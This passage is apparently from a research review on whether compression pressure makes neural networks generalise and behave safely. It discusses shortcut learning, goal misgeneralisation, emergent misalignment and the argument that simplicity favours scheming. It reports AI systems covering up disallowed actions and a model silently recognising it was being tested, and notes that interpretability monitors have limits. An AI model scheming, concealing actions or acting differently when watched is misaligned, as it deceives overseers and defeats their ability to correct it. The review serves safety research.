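
Generic compression pressure has worked best at helping learned rules extend to inputs longer than those in training. The recurrent parity networks did this without an explicit penalty, and searches that minimised description length found tiny networks that the researchers could prove correct at every length. However, penalised transformers did not learn parity, and only a model with extensive built-in structure and supervision sorted longer inputs perfectly. A fixed-size internal summary does not guarantee that a rule will extend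 to longer inputs either. Aguilar and colleagues trained transformers and two kinds of state-space model, which keep such a summary, to produce labels that repeat with a fixed period. With standard sinusoidal or learned position signals, all the models were wrong on more than 96% of positions beyond the training length. With a position signal of the right period, they made almost no errors.

Grokking alone did not get networks to combine stored facts in new ways, and weight sharing has a better record. Weight sharing is partly a form of compression, because it shortens the network's description, and partly a built-in assumption that the same operation applies at every stage.

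Models with built-in structure clearly do better when physical parameters change or values fall outside the training range. But the comparison is lopsided, because these studies compare structured models with ordinary networks rather than with networks under strong compression pressure. The orbit networks with a two-position context would be an obvious candidate for a comparison under strong compression pressure, and they have not yet been tested under changed conditions.

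Built-in structure can also be wrong. The energy channel in the model by Wang, Priye and colleagues cannot represent a system that gains energy through it. When they tried the model on such a system, it set the rate to zero. In one experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, periodic inputs with a frequency 10% too low gave slightly lower errors than the correct inputs inside the training range, but about 30 times higher errors outside it. Supplying correct periodic inputs for only some of four interacting variables gave worse results than supplying none.

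Wilson recommends letting the network represent any solution but favoring the structured ones. For instance, training can penalize a network for departing from a symmetry instead of making departures impossible. On molecules, whose properties do not change with rotation, networks with such a preference did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the networks with the preference did significantly better.

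## Whether simpler models are safer models

The hope that compression will make AI systems safer rests on a chain of claims:

1. Compression pressure leads a network to the generative law instead of a surface regularity.
2. The law still holds when conditions change, so the network stays accurate.
3. Engineers who know the law can predict how the system will behave in situations they have not tested.
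4. A network with a short description has fewer working parts, so researchers can inspect it and find faults before anyone relies on it.

Learned rules sometimes hold outside the training data and sometimes fail, and the best results under changed physical parameters came from models with a lot of built-in structure. But even a network that generalises perfectly could be unsafe. It may have learned a simple rule that nobody wanted, or a system may use accurate predictions to pursue the wrong goal.

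### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A shortcut is a surface regularity that a network uses because it is easier to learn than the intended rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. Colour is enough for almost every picture except those of polar bears, while shape works better but is harder to compute.

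Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. To measure it, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. A feature is one number in the input, and it is simpler if fewer thresholds are needed to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one threshold, because all positive examples lie above all negative ones. A 5-slab feature needs four, because the two classes occupy five alternating bands.

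After training a network, the researchers shuffled one group of features among the examples and left the rest alone. If shuffling a feature doesn't change the network's accuracy, the network is not using it. In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and any one of the 250 was enough to predict every label. Shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

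The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Both features fit the training data perfectly, but the rule for the digit is shorter, so the minimum description length principle would have favored it. If the designers wanted a vehicle detector, more compression pressure would only have strengthened the bias toward the digit.

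In another dataset, the networks used only the simple feature even though it was less accurate. It gave no information about the label in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while several 7-slab features each predicted every label. The networks scored 94 to 95% on new data.

This time an ideal description-length penalty would have favoured the complex rule, given enough data. With the simple feature, one example in ten takes a bit to correct, or 0.1 bits per example on average. A 7-slab rule needs six thresholds instead of one. At 20 bits each, the five extra thresholds take 100 bits, so the 7-slab rule gives a shorter total description after about 1,000 examples. The trained networks instead got 98% or more of their training examples right, probably by memorising many of the exceptions. The simplicity bias of gradient descent therefore differs from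 MDL and can lead to a longer total description.

Weight decay, dropout, averaging several networks, and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes all failed to remove the bias. The datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same problem is widespread. If it is, it would also weaken the common safeguard of treating low confidence as a warning that something has changed, because a network that uses only the digit remains confident when the vehicle indicates a different class.

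#### When a bias towards simplicity hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the bias to the activation function. They replaced the usual ReLU with a flexible curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

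They measured complexity by how much a network's output f rises and falls along a straight path between two training inputs:

TV = average over paths of ∫ |f′(x)| dx

An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation (TV) of 1. One that goes up to 1 and back to 0 five times has a TV of 10.

Learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU at classifying images. The simplicity bias suits this task, perhaps because researchers chose today's activation functions largely by how well they worked on images. When the networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing a category, the learned functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity prices, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing sharp jumps in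 the output.

The learned curves also sped up modular arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, networks generalised about ten times faster than with ReLU, with almost no delay after memorising. Across 22 arithmetic tasks, one shared curve raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. For addition, the curve looked like a sine wave, which makes it easy to add numbers as angles on a circle. The resulting function has high total variation but follows a short rule. These results therefore count against a preference for smooth functions, but not necessarily against a preference for short descriptions, whose length depends on the description language.

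Teney and colleagues also tested images that combined digits with photographs. ReLU networks ignored the photographs, but a different activation function could shift them toward either part of the image. To find one that favoured the photographs, the researchers needed validation images in which the digit was uninformative, so they had to know beforehand which feature was the shortcut. Even then, networks trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the digit.

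### An accurate model and the wrong goal

An accurate model of asteroid orbits is as useful for steering an asteroid toward Earth as for steering one away. The model determines what a system expects to happen after each action, but something else has to determine which outcome the system pursues.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The agents in this study played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

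When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They regard it as potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause far worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

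Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour τ in the new environment. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, meaning that the goal-directed explanation makes the behaviour more likely. The definition does not require the agent to contain an explicit statement of its goal.

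Compression pressure does not favour learning to seek the coin over learning to run right. Both behaviours earn the same reward in the training levels, and running right does not require recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback, but their experiments do not separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequent feedback.

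More varied training helped when it broke the right correlation. CoinRun generates its levels at random, so the agent had already seen a wide range of layouts, which taught it to handle obstacles but nothing about the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then pursued coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the intended goal through further training in levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information.

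These remedies are easy once someone has noticed that the coin is always at the end of the level. A complicated task may have many such coincidences. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given no indication of whether colour or shape mattered.

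The CoinRun agent also shows why a goal can be hard to find by inspection. It has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In place of the intended goal, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location. A researcher who inferred the goal from the critic alone could have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents does not remove this problem, because it takes as given the outcome an agent is judged on. An agent that adapted perfectly to every change in CoinRun but still headed for the right-hand wall would meet the theorem's conditions if reaching the wall were the chosen outcome.

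### When general means generally bad

Companies usually train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model behave badly in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it sometimes gave harmful replies to innocent messages such as "I am bored". Training on other datasets, such as risky financial advice, has the same effect.

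A model trained on harmful financial advice could learn at least two rules. It could give harmful answers only about finance, or it could give them about everything. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, but the narrow rule needs an extra condition.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions. They obtained the narrow one by penalising changes to the model's answers in other areas. They measured each solution's efficiency, which is how much it reduces the training loss for a given size of change to the weights, and its stability, which is how well it survives small disturbances. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach by these measures.

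Both measures are related to description length. In Hinton and van Camp's code, a weight takes fewer bits if it stays close to its expected value and if the network tolerates noise in it. If the expected values are the weights before the extra training, an efficient and stable change has a short description. Penalizing the length of that description would then push the model toward being harmful in general. The broader rule is more dangerous here, and it also has a shorter description, as one would expect from the compression hypothesis.

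Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution without adding such a penalty. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed over time. None of the 29 schedules reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* clearly improved behaviour elsewhere while matching or lowering the training loss. Apparent exceptions shrank as the researchers asked more test questions. However, all the runs may have ended up in the same region of solutions, so the experiment does not show that narrow solutions are rare.

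Part of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training rather than generalising from the new data. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The most up-voted answers caused less broad misalignment than the most down-voted ones, but they still caused some, even though good chemistry answers contain no rule of bad conduct to generalise.

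Emergent misalignment also depends on details unrelated to harm. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the models could be pushed into and out of misalignment repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. The comparison of general and narrow solutions is therefore good evidence that a simple solution can be a bad one, but weaker evidence of how often this will happen.

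### The argument that simplicity favours deception

A model might also behave well during training because it has worked out that doing so will help it achieve some other goal later. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues called this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Joe Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and called such a model a schemer.

The simplicity argument compares what different models have to store. An honest model needs a goal that matches what its trainers want, including all its qualifications. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including one with a very short description, such as acquiring as much computing power as possible. It can use its knowledge of training to work out what its trainers will reward, so it does not need to store good behaviour as a separate goal. If training favours short descriptions, it may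 favour the schemer.

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while an honest model's goals have to be benign, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and is given 100 new inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training data, and only one is entirely correct. Yet networks often do well on new inputs. The argument fails because training is not equally likely to produce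 each set of answers.

This is a strong objection to the bare count but a weaker one to the simplicity argument, because a preference for simple functions is one of the main explanations of why networks generalise. If that preference rules out most of the 2¹⁰⁰ answers, it could also favour a short goal over a long one. In a separate reply to this, Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained network contains a distinct goal that training could swap for a simpler one while leaving everything else unchanged.

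Success at preventing overfitting is only weak evidence that the same methods prevent scheming. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on held-out data, and they have spent decades discarding methods that failed such tests. But a schemer would pass any test it recognised, so testing may not reveal which methods fail to prevent scheming.

How much a short goal matters depends on the form of the preference for simplicity. If a description of K bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), only the difference in length counts. A goal that saves 10 bits makes a model about 1,000 times more likely, even if the rest of its description takes a billion bits. But Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers fitted a prior proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β is an exponent. With β = 0.5 and a total of a billion bits, saving 10 bits changes the exponent by only

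0.5 × 10 / √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016

which makes the model about 0.01% more likely. Nobody has measured the equivalent preference for goals in large models, and a formula fitted to small transformers may not apply to them.

The saving may also be small. A model trained on human writing already represents a lot about what people want, so an honest goal could be a short pointer to that knowledge. A schemer has to keep working out how to look honest, which takes computation, so a preference for fast solutions would disfavor scheming.

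The experiments so far bear on only parts of the argument. The CoinRun agent had a simple, wrong goal, but it did not hide it and failed as soon as the coin moved. Models with emergent misalignment give harmful answers openly. However, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attempts by Claude and other recent AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Such incidents show that concealment is a practical problem, but they do not show that a preference for simplicity caused it.

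### Are compact networks easier to inspect?

Even if a short description does not guarantee a good goal, it might help researchers see what a network has learned. But making a network narrower could make this harder. According to the theory of superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so a narrower network would mix more concepts in each one. Removing connections, by contrast, leaves researchers fewer paths to trace.

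Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the second approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model was using it.

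The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quotation, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. This method is flawed because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed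 in the same way.

This is the best support here for the claim about inspection, because reading the mechanism revealed a failure in advance. It also weakens the hope that a simple mechanism will be correct. The circuit is tiny and easy to understand, but it computes an average that correlates with nesting depth in short lists, rather than computing the depth itself.

A network can also be easier to interpret even if its description is longer. The description has to record which weights survive as well as their values. If one in 1,000 survives, its position takes about 11 bits, and doubling the size of the network adds roughly one more bit per surviving weight. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network while keeping the number of surviving weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, probably because each neuron had fewer connections, although its description was slightly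 longer.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero worsens its predictions. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. An early method for linking a sparse model to an existing dense one may avoid some of these problems.

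*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

#### Ordinary networks may be readable already

Other recent work questions whether networks need to be sparse. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, it estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. This estimate depends on what counts as one job, and the paper presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

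Cammarata also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories but did not mix unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had several for different kinds. If this holds generally, limiting a network's size makes its concepts coarser but no harder to interpret. A coarse concept could still obscure a distinction that matters for safety.

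*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that neurons in language models have short descriptions and predictable activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, and finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. It also finds that changing a single fact usually requires altering many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Understanding each neuron separately is therefore not enough to explain a behaviour that depends on many of them together.

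For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain models fully, but it has now moved away from that goal. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less of it.

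Lindsey considers it more practical to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which uses text as a bottleneck. One language model describes a set of activations in text, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

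The compression here happens in the inspection tool, so the model under study can stay as large and complicated as before. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, which is the ability a scheming model would need. The tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.
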